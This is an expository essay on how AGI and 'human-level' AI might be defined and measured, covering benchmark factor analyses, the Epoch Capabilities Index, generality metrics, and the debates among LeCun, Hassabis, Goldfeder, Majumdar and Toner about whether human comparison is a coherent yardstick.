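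Prices cause a similar problem because the survey definitions require machines to be both better and cheaper than people. A fall in the price of chips could therefore bring about HLMI without making any machine more capable. Cost already matters in freelance work. The Center for AI Safety gave Fable 5 a budget of up to $150 for each project, and the median price of the projects was $200, so a machine that matches the freelancer on such a project may save the client very little.

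Adoption can also take a long time. Sarma and colleagues note that two to four decades passed between US factories first adopting electricity and a large rise in productivity across the sector. AI may spread faster, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. But Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, reported that in July 2026 Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, still saw no significant effect of AI on the US labour market. Economists disagree about whether AI is already hurting some groups, especially young workers. Even if McCrory is right, that does not show that the models lack ability.

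This objection applies mainly to definitions that count the jobs machines have taken over. GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and METR's time horizon test what a model can do when given the work, so its score does not depend on whether employers use it or the law allows them to. The market still influences which tasks GDPval and the Remote Labor Index include, because both select work that people pay for.

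Supporters of work-based tests can reply that employers, workers and governments need to know how AI performs in real jobs, and that other tests have been poor guides to this. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, note that benchmarks tend to contain easily graded tasks. They tested models on work that their organisation, Epoch AI, does regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and held them to the standards they would expect of a colleague. The best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. The following month, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. These tests reflect the needs of one small research organisation, but its staff know what good work there looks like.

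GPT-6 Astra shows why such tests are useful. It learned the games in ARC-AGI-3 at least as efficiently as people, but it matched the freelancers on only about a fifth of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. The tools may explain part of the difference. The test computers run Linux, which does not support Photoshop or some other programs that designers normally use, so models have to use alternatives. A freelancer who had to switch programs would probably do worse too.

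## Whether machine abilities share a common factor

Researchers test whether skill at one kind of task usually goes with skill at another by comparing many models' scores on the same benchmarks and looking for correlations. The results of a single model, such as GPT-6 Astra, can't show this. Psychologists use the same method with people's scores on mental tests. Nearly all the correlations in people are positive, and the general factor, *g*, is the part that the tests share.

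### How factor analysis works

The thousand people in the earlier example took two verbal tests and two spatial ones. The table shows how their scores correlate. A correlation of 1 means two scores rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means neither helps to predict the other.

| | Vocabulary | History | Rotating shapes | Folding paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| History | 0.7 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
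| Rotating shapes | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Folding paper | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1 |

The simplest way to summarise such a table is *principal component analysis*. This method first rescales the scores so that they vary equally on each test. It then finds the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the tests that captures as much of the variation among people as possible. Here all four tests get the same weight, so the first component amounts to a person's average score.

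Every row of this table adds up to the same total, 1 + 0.7 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 2.5, which is therefore the size of the first component. The four tests have a total variance of 4, so this component accounts for 62.5% of it. The second component is the difference between a person's verbal and spatial scores. Its size is 1 + 0.7 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.9, or 22.5% of the variance. If the tests were uncorrelated, each component would account for 25%.

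Factor analysis in the strict sense also separates out whatever is peculiar to each test, including luck on the day. A factor model that fits the table exactly attributes 40% of the variance to a general factor, 30% to verbal and spatial factors, and 30% to the individual tests. The general factor's share is 62.5% or 40% depending on the method, so studies that use different methods are only roughly comparable.

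In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute distinguishes *g* as a statistical pattern from *g* as a cause. Strong evidence supports the pattern. General factors from independently built test batteries correlate above 0.95, and *g* helps predict people's education, job performance and health. Spearman thought the cause was a kind of mental energy, while later psychologists proposed efficient neurons or a particular network of brain regions.

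But the pattern doesn't require a single cause. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that it arises if each test draws on many small mental processes and the tests share some of them. Suppose there are 100 such processes, all equally important, which vary independently from person to person. If each test uses 50 of them at random, any two tests share about 25, so their scores correlate at about 0.5, although nothing in the mind corresponds to general ability. Another theory is that separate abilities help one another develop, as when a large vocabulary makes it easier to learn from books.

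### Studies of language models

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 benchmarks. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% in typical studies of people. One possible reason is that people get tired and lose concentration during long tests, which weakens the correlations between their scores.

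According to Krakauer, Ilić and Gignac preferred to call their factor "artificial general achievement" because it resembled acquired knowledge more than the ability to solve new problems. They did not call it artificial general intelligence because their benchmarks covered less than a full human intelligence test does, and they would expect real AGI to appear in spatial tests as well as verbal ones.

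The *ADELE technical blog* notes that a 2023 study led by Ryan Burnell, who later led DeepMind's work on ten faculties, instead found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The blog attributes such conflicting results partly to the choice of tests, because factor analysis needs a set of tests that covers nearly all the relevant abilities. Psychologists took decades to assemble such a set for people, and machines may need a different one. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor explained 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks, but interprets this partly as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing.

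### The rise and possible fall of the factor

Krakauer studied whether the general factor changes as models develop, using published scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro in late 2025. More than half of the scores were missing, because developers rarely test old models on new benchmarks or new models on old ones.

The main analysis therefore uses only the 19 models with scores on all five benchmarks: MMLU (questions on many academic subjects), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (short programs) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). The first component accounted for 90% of the variance and weighted the five benchmarks almost equally. On a scale from 0 for the lowest-scoring model to 100 for the highest, Llama 2 70B Chat was at 0, GPT-4 at 58, and o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 at 100.

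Part of the first component's 90% share arises only because newer models are better at everything. A study that mixed four-year-olds with adults would find a very strong general factor for the same reason. When Krakauer subtracted the average improvement over time from each benchmark, the share fell to 77%.

Krakauer also analysed the models in separate periods, leaving out GPQA Diamond to include more of them.

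| Release period | Models | Share of variance on the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

With GPQA Diamond included, the share fell from 92% in the second period to 77% in the third.

Krakauer argues that, at the peak, all the leading companies used the same method, training larger models on more data, so their models improved at everything together. The companies then diverged. Some built models that reason at length before answering, some added special training in code, and many gave their models tools such as search engines and code interpreters.

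The evidence for the fall is weak. The 64% comes from four models. When Krakauer shuffled the scores of the eight models in the second period, which removes any real correlation, the first component still exceeded 61% about one time in twenty, and chance matters even more with four models. The fall from 92% to 77% is based on seven models in each period. A second factor would be good evidence of specialisation, but none was statistically significant in any group large enough to test.

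Benchmarks that had become too easy could also explain the fall. As models approach full marks, the differences between their scores shrink, and more of the remaining difference is due to luck. This lowers the correlations even if the underlying abilities are as closely linked as before. Krakauer points out that such benchmarks are useless for factor analysis, but doesn't rule them out as the cause of the fall. The part of the explanation about tools has another weakness, because these benchmarks were designed for models working without tools.

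Krakauer also sees trade-offs between abilities after removing the general factor, when seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24. But the arithmetic nearly guarantees this result. Removing a component that weights five benchmarks equally is the same as subtracting each model's average, so a model that is above its average on some benchmarks must be below it on others. If the remaining scores have equal variance, their average correlation must be −0.25, even if getting better at one thing never makes a model worse at another.

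MATH still correlated with GPQA Diamond at 0.59, and GSM8K with HumanEval at 0.53. This suggests that hard reasoning and routine step-by-step work are partly separate abilities.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

If one factor accounts for most of the variation, a single number should describe a model fairly well. Epoch AI assumes this in its *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), which combined 41 benchmarks as of June 2026, according to its *Overview*. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Epoch AI wrote with researchers from Google DeepMind.

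The index adapts *item response theory*, which testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. It estimates the models' abilities and the benchmarks' difficulties together. For instance, if an old model and a new one share only one benchmark, their scores on it indicate how far apart their abilities are. The new model's other scores then help show how hard the newer benchmarks are.

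Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability (its ECI), and D is the benchmark's difficulty. When the two are equal, the expected score is 50%. The slope, α, determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model whose ECI rises from 140 to 150 should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

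The scale has no maximum, and its units are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the original GPT-4 scores 126. Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026 its newsletter, the Epoch Brief, reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it later that month.

Small differences in ECI mean little. In Epoch AI's summer data, Fable 5 scored 162.5 and Opus 5 scored 161.6, but each score had a 90% interval about six points wide.

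There is good evidence that assuming a common factor works as an approximation. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. It warns that including models from many years inflates such correlations. *Messier* (2026) fitted a simpler one-number formula to a different collection of benchmarks and ranked 74 models in much the same order as the ECI.

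However, the formula cannot represent a jagged profile of abilities. It predicts that a model with a higher ECI will do better on every benchmark, and that two models with the same ECI will get the same score on each one. Any departure counts as noise. Yet OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had more than twice Fable 5.2's pass rate on a set of legal assignments, although the two models have almost the same ECI. Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI even if it is very capable in its own field, and it publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity.

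In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Burnham searched the data behind the ECI for variation that the single number does not capture. These data cover a much wider range of tasks than Krakauer's five benchmarks, and the first component accounted for only about half of their variance. A second, much weaker component was borderline statistically significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at tasks such as operating a computer but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

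An ECI also doesn't correspond to any amount of human ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) contrasts it with METR's time horizon, which has a meaningful unit, the time a task takes a person. Without such a unit, Epoch AI can combine many kinds of benchmark, but the result is harder to interpret. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon.

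### Generality in a single system

A general factor describes a population, so it can't show how general any one system is. José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed a measure for individual systems in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (2021). They separate capability, which is the difficulty of the tasks a system can handle, from generality, which is how consistently it succeeds on all tasks up to a given difficulty. This resembles the distinction between level and breadth, except that a system doesn't become less general by failing at tasks beyond its level.

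Suppose two systems each try 50 tasks at five levels of difficulty. Half of the tasks at each level are verbal and half are spatial.

| Difficulty | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| 2 | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| 3 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| 4 | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| 5 (hardest) | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Total | 25 of 50 | 25 of 50 |

System A can do verbal tasks up to level 3 and spatial tasks up to level 2. System B can do verbal tasks at all five levels but no spatial tasks. Both score 50%, and if we count B's spatial limit as zero, both have an average limit of 2.5 levels. They are equally capable in this sense, but A is much more general because its two limits are one level apart, while B's are five levels apart. A system that did every level 1 task and nothing else would be very general but not very capable.

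How general a model appears depends on how testers define difficulty. GPT-4 failed to find the missing letter in "do_r". This task is very easy for people, so the failure counts heavily against GPT-4's generality if testers define difficulty by human performance. If they instead rank tasks by how many models fail at them, the task may count as hard, and GPT-4 would then look more general.

### What could produce a common factor

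Even a perfect common factor would not show that any model has general intelligence. Suppose three models score 40%, 60% and 80% on mathematics, and 1%, 2% and 3% on long-term memory. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, so one factor accounts for all the variance, but all three models have almost no long-term memory.

Burnham describes two possible reasons for the common factor. If it is "deep", a single underlying ability affects how well models do at apparently unrelated tasks, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. If it is "contingent", the abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases. Burnham takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models were not also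 exceptional at advanced mathematics in the 2025 data.

The contingent explanation is more plausible for models than for people, because nobody designs people to do well on a whole set of tests. Krakauer's 39 models came from only seven organisations, which trained them on overlapping collections of text, built them to improve on earlier models and knew which benchmarks would be used to judge them.

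Model size is another possible cause, since larger models trained with more computing power tend to do better at most tasks. Researchers could test this by comparing models trained with the same amount of computation. If size is the main cause, the correlations should be much weaker among those models. Krakauer's correction for release date is only a partial substitute, because companies often release large and small models together. GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, for example, came out on the same day, with ECIs of 150, 146 and 141.

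Researchers could study the effect of shared training data by training otherwise identical models with and without one kind of material, such as computer code. If removing the code made a model worse at both programming and logic puzzles, the two abilities would be linked in some way. If it made the model worse only at programming, the abilities may normally rise together just because developers' training text includes material for both.

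Similar benchmarks could also create a common factor, and testing this requires tasks unlike the existing ones. Burnham suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual and models have not trained on, then checking whether scores on it follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know what a model saw in training, so they can't be sure what is unusual for it. Burnham also suspects that benchmarks get more attention when the best models do badly on them, which would make any collection of unusual benchmarks unrepresentative.

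A more direct experiment is to train a model on one ability and see whether others improve. In Yoran and colleagues' small models, skill with artificial sequences did not carry over to real data. This result fits the contingent explanation, but a larger model might carry over more of what it learned from one task to another.

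## Whether "human-level" is a coherent yardstick

Researchers can use a common factor to rank models against one another, but not to compare a model with a person. Most definitions of AGI depend on that comparison, which critics have challenged. Some argue that people differ too much to provide a single standard, or that human ability is itself specialised. Others think machines' abilities are too uneven to have an overall level, or that no evidence could settle whether a machine is generally intelligent.

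### Which people?

Suppose a test consists of 100 recordings of birdsong, and the score is the number of species named correctly. A machine scores 60. The human scores below are invented.

| Human baseline | Score | The machine's result |
|---|---|---|
| Median adult | 5 | Far above human level |
| Median professional ornithologist | 70 | Somewhat below human level |
| Best person in the world | 98 | Far below human level |

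Existing definitions of AGI span this whole range. Genewein and colleagues use roughly the median individual, Hendrycks and colleagues a well-educated adult, and Morris and colleagues various percentiles of skilled adults. Sarma and colleagues describe a stricter idea, "top human-expert dominating AI", which must match or exceed the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Companies' definitions are often vaguer. Fletcher and Khan (2026) note in *Pathways to AGI* that the definitions from Microsoft, OpenAI and Google could all refer to the best person at each task, a person picked at random, or an average over everyone. Comparing a machine with a person picked at random gives only a probability that the machine will win, not a threshold. The best chess player and the best surgeon are different people, so a machine that had to match the best person at each task would need to be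 more capable than any individual who has ever lived.

The baseline also depends on the date and on what tools people may use. An ornithologist with a good birdsong app might score 95 instead of 70. Genewein and colleagues refer to the median individual of today because the human threshold rises as tools improve. Without a fixed date, the standard for AI would keep rising as people used better AI.

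*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) concludes that "human-level intelligence" is a sociological comparison and can't serve as a definition. There is no standard set of tasks, no agreed way to combine a person's abilities into one level, and no fixed limit on the time and tools a person may use.

Testers can resolve the contradiction in the table by naming the comparison group, the tasks, the tools and the date. For the group, Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with upper secondary education. The machine is better than the median adult and worse than the median ornithologist, just as a tall jockey may be shorter than every player on a basketball team. Comparisons with different groups can give different results without making either height or "human-level" incoherent.

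But "human-level" then has to be used with a specified group, and someone has to choose that group to suit the purpose. A hospital considering a diagnostic program should compare it with doctors, while a patient who cannot see a doctor may only need it to be better than guessing. Naming the group makes the choice visible, but Fletcher and Khan add that the choice is never neutral. Early IQ tests, for instance, favoured some kinds of knowledge over others, and people used the results for political ends.

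### Whether people are general

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, objects to calling human intelligence general. He offered what he called a "quasi-mathematical demonstration" in an interview, AI Podcast Clips' *Yann LeCun*.

About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. If each fibre is simply on or off, the eye sends the brain a pattern of a million bits. Recognising something, such as a face, means having a rule that answers yes or no to every possible pattern. Two fibres would give four patterns (00, 01, 10 and 11), and with two possible answers for each pattern, there would be 2⁴, or 16, possible rules. Three fibres would give 8 patterns and 256 rules. A million fibres give 2^1,000,000 patterns and 2^(2^1,000,000) rules. In the interview, LeCun mistakenly gave the number of patterns as the number of rules, but he gave the correct number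 when he repeated the argument in 2025.

A rough calculation shows that almost all of these rules are beyond any human brain. The brain has something like 100 trillion connections. If 32 bits are enough to describe each one, there are at most 2^3,200,000,000,000,000 possible brains. The exponent in that number has 16 digits, while the exponent in the number of rules has 301,030.

LeCun also imagines a surgeon cutting a baby's optic nerve and reconnecting the fibres in a random but fixed order. The eye would still send the same information, but LeCun is sure the child would never see as well as other people. Neurons in the visual cortex mostly connect to their neighbours, which works only if neighbouring fibres carry neighbouring parts of the image. He says we feel general because we can't imagine the tasks outside our comprehension.

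The count is correct, but nearly all the rules it includes are random lists of yeses and noes, which have no pattern to learn and would be useless to know. Any computer that people could build could also store only a negligible fraction of them. Nothing is general by this standard, so we can't use it to judge whether people are more general than a chess program.

LeCun made the same case more bluntly on a podcast in 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that he said the term is meant to refer to human-level intelligence, and that human intelligence is highly specialised. That December, Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence.

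Hassabis accepted the practical lesson of the no-free-lunch theorem, that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the kinds of problem it learns from. But he called a system general if its architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks that human brains and today's large AI models both come close to this. Elon Musk publicly sided with him.

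LeCun and Hassabis also disagreed about chess. LeCun said that people are terrible at it because they don't have the memory to search through many lines of play. Hassabis answered that it is amazing that people invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Goldfeder and colleagues, who include LeCun, argue that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest player ever, is good only compared with other people, and that it is no longer particularly difficult to write a program that beats him.

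Carlsen's losses to computers are evidence about his level of skill at chess, not the breadth of his abilities. Kasparov lost to Deep Blue but was still the more general of the two. Hassabis's examples are harder to answer. Goldfeder and colleagues say that people adapt extremely well within the range of tasks they evolved to handle. People didn't evolve to design aircraft, yet they do it, so either that range is very wide or people can go far beyond it.

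However, Hassabis's own standard is too easy to meet. With unlimited time and memory, a cheap home computer could also learn anything computable if it ran a program that tried every possible explanation of its data. Goldfeder and colleagues similarly argue that even if a brain could in principle compute anything, real people have limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

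Nothing is general by LeCun's standard, while almost any computer is general by Hassabis's. It is more useful to ask how wide a range of tasks a system can learn with realistic amounts of time and data, which is close to what Chollet's definition measures.

LeCun and Hassabis agree on more than their exchange suggests. Both accept that finite systems must specialise and that people are far from perfect at chess. LeCun's count refutes the claim that people are universally intelligent, but Hassabis doesn't make that claim. Both also compare machines with people. Fortune (2026) reported that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, each said large language models were not a path to human-level intelligence, and Hassabis called the systems of the time "nowhere near" it. LeCun objects to calling the human level general, but his objection doesn't show that measuring machines against people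 is a mistake.

### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues go further and argue that AI research should stop aiming at the human level. They sort definitions of AGI by whether a system must already be able to do the tasks or only be able to learn them. They also sort them by whether the tasks are all tasks, all important tasks, all tasks people can do, or only the important tasks people can do.

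They also think a goal for the field should be feasible, consistent and possible to assess, and that each of the well-known definitions fails at least one of these criteria. Hendrycks and colleagues' definition is inconsistent because they call a human range of abilities general. Legg and Hutter's is not feasible because no finite agent could do well in every computable environment. Nobody can assess whether a system meets OpenAI's definition because the list of economically valuable tasks keeps growing.

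Their alternative is *superhuman adaptable intelligence* (SAI). An SAI can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans cannot. It does not have to be good at everything at once, and the measure of progress is how quickly it learns something new.

Goldfeder and colleagues expect the best systems to be specialists, because resources are limited and unrelated tasks can compete for space in the same model. AlphaFold, for example, predicts protein structures so well because its designers built and trained it for that one purpose. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that a machine that also had to fold laundry would predict protein structures as well, unless it had separate parts for the two jobs.

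Unlike a test of only whether a machine matches people, a measure of learning speed can distinguish between two machines that both do, because one may learn faster than the other.

The criticisms of rival definitions are less convincing. Legg and Hutter proposed a scale that gives every agent a score. They did not set strong performance in all environments as a target, so their definition is not infeasible even if no agent can achieve that.

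SAI has some of the same problems as the definitions it is supposed to replace. Goldfeder and colleagues reject human baselines as the anchor for progress, but testing whether a system exceeds people at a task still requires choosing which people to measure it against. "Any task humans can do" also covers at least as many tasks as "most economically valuable work". The definition includes non-human tasks only if they have utility, which Goldfeder and colleagues leave undefined. They mention economic value and social agreement as possibilities and consider the choice largely irrelevant to their argument. But it would matter a great deal to anyone applying the definition, because it determines which tasks to test.

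Any comparison of learning speed also has to specify a unit. One system might learn a game in fewer moves than another but use a thousand times as much computing power between moves. ARC-AGI-3, which counts only actions, would rank the first system higher, while a test of energy use might reverse the order.

### A line that machines cross many times

Goertzel's remark to Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point" suggests that a machine would pass it at a single moment as it improves. A machine with uneven abilities would pass it at different times on different tasks. Suppose a machine's score doubles every year on each of five tasks, and the human baseline is always 1. If its five starting scores are all different and below 1, it will reach the baseline at a different time on each task.

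| Task | Score now | Reaches human level | Score in four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 8 | 3 years ago | 128 |
| Translation | 2 | 1 year ago | 32 |
| Programming | 1 | Now | 16 |
| Film editing | 1/4 | In 2 years | 4 |
| Remembering last week's work | 1/16 | In 4 years | 1 |

The date when this machine reaches human level can vary by up to seven years, depending on the rule used. It never resembles a person, and by the time it matches people at everything, it is already far beyond them at most things.

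The AI policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) thinks the unevenness of AI's abilities has made the older way of talking about AGI unworkable, because AI may meet one definition years before it meets another. If AI had progressed smoothly from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a human, it would have met all the common definitions at about the same time, and the differences between them would hardly have mattered.

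This problem may last. Toner argues in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* that we should expect AI's abilities to stay extremely uneven. One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI* makes a related point with drawings that show human and machine abilities as partly overlapping areas. The machine's area grows, but some human abilities stay outside it, and even a few of these gaps can keep a machine from doing a whole job.

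The word "level" works for people because their abilities tend to correlate. AI systems are less predictable. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* observes that a system that outperforms people on advanced problems sometimes gets elementary ones wrong, or answers a question correctly in one wording but not in another that a person would consider equivalent.

Unevenness doesn't make the yardstick incoherent, because a strict rule can still give a definite answer. Any system, however uneven, either gets full marks on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale or doesn't. By a similar rule, the machine in the table will become human-level in four years.

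It does make "human-level" a poor yardstick for warning people of AI's effects. Anyone who waited for the machine in the table to match people at everything before considering the effects on translators would be five years late. For most purposes, the dates when it matches people at each task are more useful than the date when it matches them at every task.

### Generality depends on the tasks

Majumdar's main argument is mathematical and concerns the word "general" more than "human". In Majumdar's framework, an agent can be called an AGI only relative to a specified family of tasks, a distribution (how often each task comes up), a way of scoring performance, and a budget of resources such as computing time. The agent must then satisfy nine conditions. One is breadth, which means reaching a set score on all but a small tolerated fraction of tasks. Others include adapting quickly, transferring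 learning between tasks, being robust to changes, and accurately estimating its own chance of success.

Suppose an agent can do every office task but no physical ones, and the tolerated failure rate is 10%. The same agent has the required breadth if physical tasks make up 5% of the task distribution, but not if they make up 20%.

Majumdar's first theorem is that the verdict can change in this way. The proof uses two extreme distributions, one that always presents a single task the agent does well and one that always presents a single task it does badly. Majumdar then sets the pass marks between the two scores. This shows that some distributions lead to different verdicts, but not that realistic ones do. The proof also doesn't establish all nine conditions. Transfer, for example, requires the agent to improve with practice on other tasks, which a high score doesn't guarantee.

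In the second theorem, Majumdar says that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution of tasks can make an agent lose its status as an AGI, but the change used in the proof is not arbitrarily small. The proof adds a task that the agent fails and gives it a larger share of the distribution than the tolerated failure rate. If the tolerance is 5%, the new task has to make up more than 5% of all tasks. An agent well within the limit keeps its status under small changes. If it fails 1% of tasks, no change that moves less than 4% of the distribution can push its failures above 5%.

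A theorem about robustness has a similar gap. Majumdar considers an agent robust if no permitted change to the tasks makes it noticeably worse on more than a tolerated fraction of them. According to the theorem, an agent fails this condition if some permitted change makes it noticeably worse on any fraction of tasks, however small. That is true only if the tolerance is zero. With a tolerance of 5%, an agent that gets worse on 1% of tasks still passes.

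Majumdar also argues that no computer program could correctly determine from the code of every possible agent whether it is an AGI, so an AI could not reliably certify itself or its successors. The proof relies on Rice's theorem, which limits what programs can determine about other programs. But the theorem covers programs that may run forever, while Majumdar's agents have limited resources. If the list of tasks were finite, a tester could run an agent on all of them. Even where the theorem applies, it rules out only a method that works for every possible agent. A tester could still estimate how well a particular agent performs by running it on a random sample of tasks.

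These problems don't undermine the idea that generality depends on the tasks, largely because Majumdar assumed it from the start. A definition that includes a distribution of tasks produces different results for different distributions. The assumption is still reasonable, because the universal measure, which was supposed to avoid choosing tasks, turned out to depend on the choice of reference machine.

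Majumdar concludes that forecasts of when AGI will arrive have no formal meaning unless they specify the tasks. This objection does not apply to forecasts that do specify them, or to comparisons with people on a stated set of tasks.

The human yardstick may even help here, because what people do is an obvious source for the distribution of tasks. Researchers could sample tasks in proportion to the hours that a country's population spends on them. Hardly any individual would pass this test, since few accountants can also rewire a house and teach the violin. But many people could have learned any one of those skills. This suggests that if people are general at all, it is because of what they can learn, not what they can already do.

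### Whether evidence can settle the matter

People who agree on a machine's test results may still disagree about whether it is an AGI. Aguilera Briones explains this with an idea from the philosopher W. B. Gallie, who argued that competent speakers will always disagree about certain words, including some from politics, art and morality, because these words evaluate as well as describe. Two people may know the same facts about a country and still disagree about whether it is a democracy, since each is partly saying what a good political system should be like.

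"Intelligence" meets several of Gallie's conditions. The word is a compliment, the concept has many parts, people revise it when they meet new cases, and the rival sides know that they use it differently. Aguilera Briones doesn't claim that it meets all the conditions. Another condition is that both sides accept the same original example, and Aguilera Briones leaves open whether AGI has such an example. The partial match supports, but doesn't prove, the prediction that better evidence about what machines can do will not be enough to end the dispute.

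Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart also find in *Unsocial Intelligence* that definitions of human-level AI contain incompatible values and assumptions. A later paper, *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), recommends that researchers replace the single goal with several specific ones and involve more people in choosing them.

Aguilera Briones would keep the term but examine who controls it by asking who wrote a definition, who profits if a machine meets it, who certifies the result and who may change the rules. The best definition depends on its purpose. If people only want a shared vocabulary, some vagueness does no harm. A forecaster needs something that follows a measurable trend. A regulator who wants to act before a danger arrives may accept false alarms, but a court deciding whether a company has fulfilled a contract cannot.

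A less pessimistic explanation of the disagreement is that AGI is like a vaguely described destination, whose ambiguity matters only when you get close. Somebody driving from Edinburgh to "London" doesn't need an address for the first few hundred miles. Near the city they do, because Heathrow and Greenwich are both in London and about 20 miles apart. On this view, arguments about whether AGI has arrived are a sign that machines are close to it, and don't show that the idea was empty.

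Oriol Vinyals, a leader of Google's Gemini project, said in 2026 that if he had seen the current models seven years earlier, he would probably have called them AGI (reported by The Decoder). On closer inspection, though, they still couldn't learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs. A critic could equally say that Vinyals had raised his standard for AGI once the models met it.

Toner uses a similar image, describing AGI as a fuzzy cloud of related ideas, but draws a different lesson. When every real system was narrow, the term usefully indicated a direction. Current systems are inside the cloud, beyond some people's definitions and well short of others', so the term no longer does this. Toner thinks it had stopped being useful by 2022. One speaker may mean a chatbot with tools, another an AI that could run civilisation without people, and a third a machine with a conscious mind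 like ours.

The travel comparison works best if everyone has the same destination. Matching the median adult is plausibly a stage on the way to matching the best experts, but consciousness may be a separate goal. A machine could do every job and still not count as AGI to someone who thinks AGI requires a mind.

The dispute so far fits both explanations, but they lead to different expectations about what will happen once machines have met every definition that concerns ability. If the travel comparison is right, the argument should then fade, because nobody will need an exact definition any more. If Gallie's idea applies, people will keep arguing, because they will still disagree about what deserves to be called intelligent.

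### The case for keeping the comparison

People are the only example of general intelligence that nearly everyone accepts. Goldfeder and colleagues attribute this argument to Hendrycks and colleagues and to Morris and colleagues, and reject it because they don't think people are general. But even they praise the human ability to learn an enormous range of skills, and nobody has proposed a better example. Without an example, a definition of general intelligence has to come from theory alone, as the universal measure does, and researchers have little to check it against.

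If people are the shared example, "AGI" also comes closer to meeting Gallie's conditions, which would explain why the argument persists. The rival sides agree that people have general intelligence but disagree about which feature makes them generally intelligent: what they know, how they learn, what work they do or what they experience.

Comparisons with people are also hard to avoid. Toner suggests replacing AGI with specific milestones, such as AI that fully automates AI research, AI that is as adaptable as people, and AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, also wants clearer milestones. Hendrycks and colleagues already separate some of these ideas from AGI. They use "recursive AI" for a system that can do all of AI research by itself, and "replacement AI" for one that does almost every task, including physical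 ones, better and more cheaply than people. These milestones are more precise than "human-level", but each still refers to something people do now.

The most practical reason to compare machines with people is that employers do. In a labour market, the human level is roughly the point at which somemight choose the machine, although nothing in the theory of intelligence makes that level special. Metz (2026), in *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*, reports researchers' view that AI is different in kind from human intelligence, far better at some tasks and far worse at others. Knowing which tasks AI does better can still help economists predict the effects on employment. Entry-level programmers had reason to worry, while the effect on many other occupations was unclear. Rapid improvement at a particular kind of work may show which workers will be affected next.

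This supports comparing people and machines one task at a time more than it supports a single human level, since an employer who needs a translator doesn't care whether the machine can also edit films. A single threshold is useful, though, for questions about the whole economy. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* uses a definition under which an employer would prefer to hire an AI over a person for almost any job.

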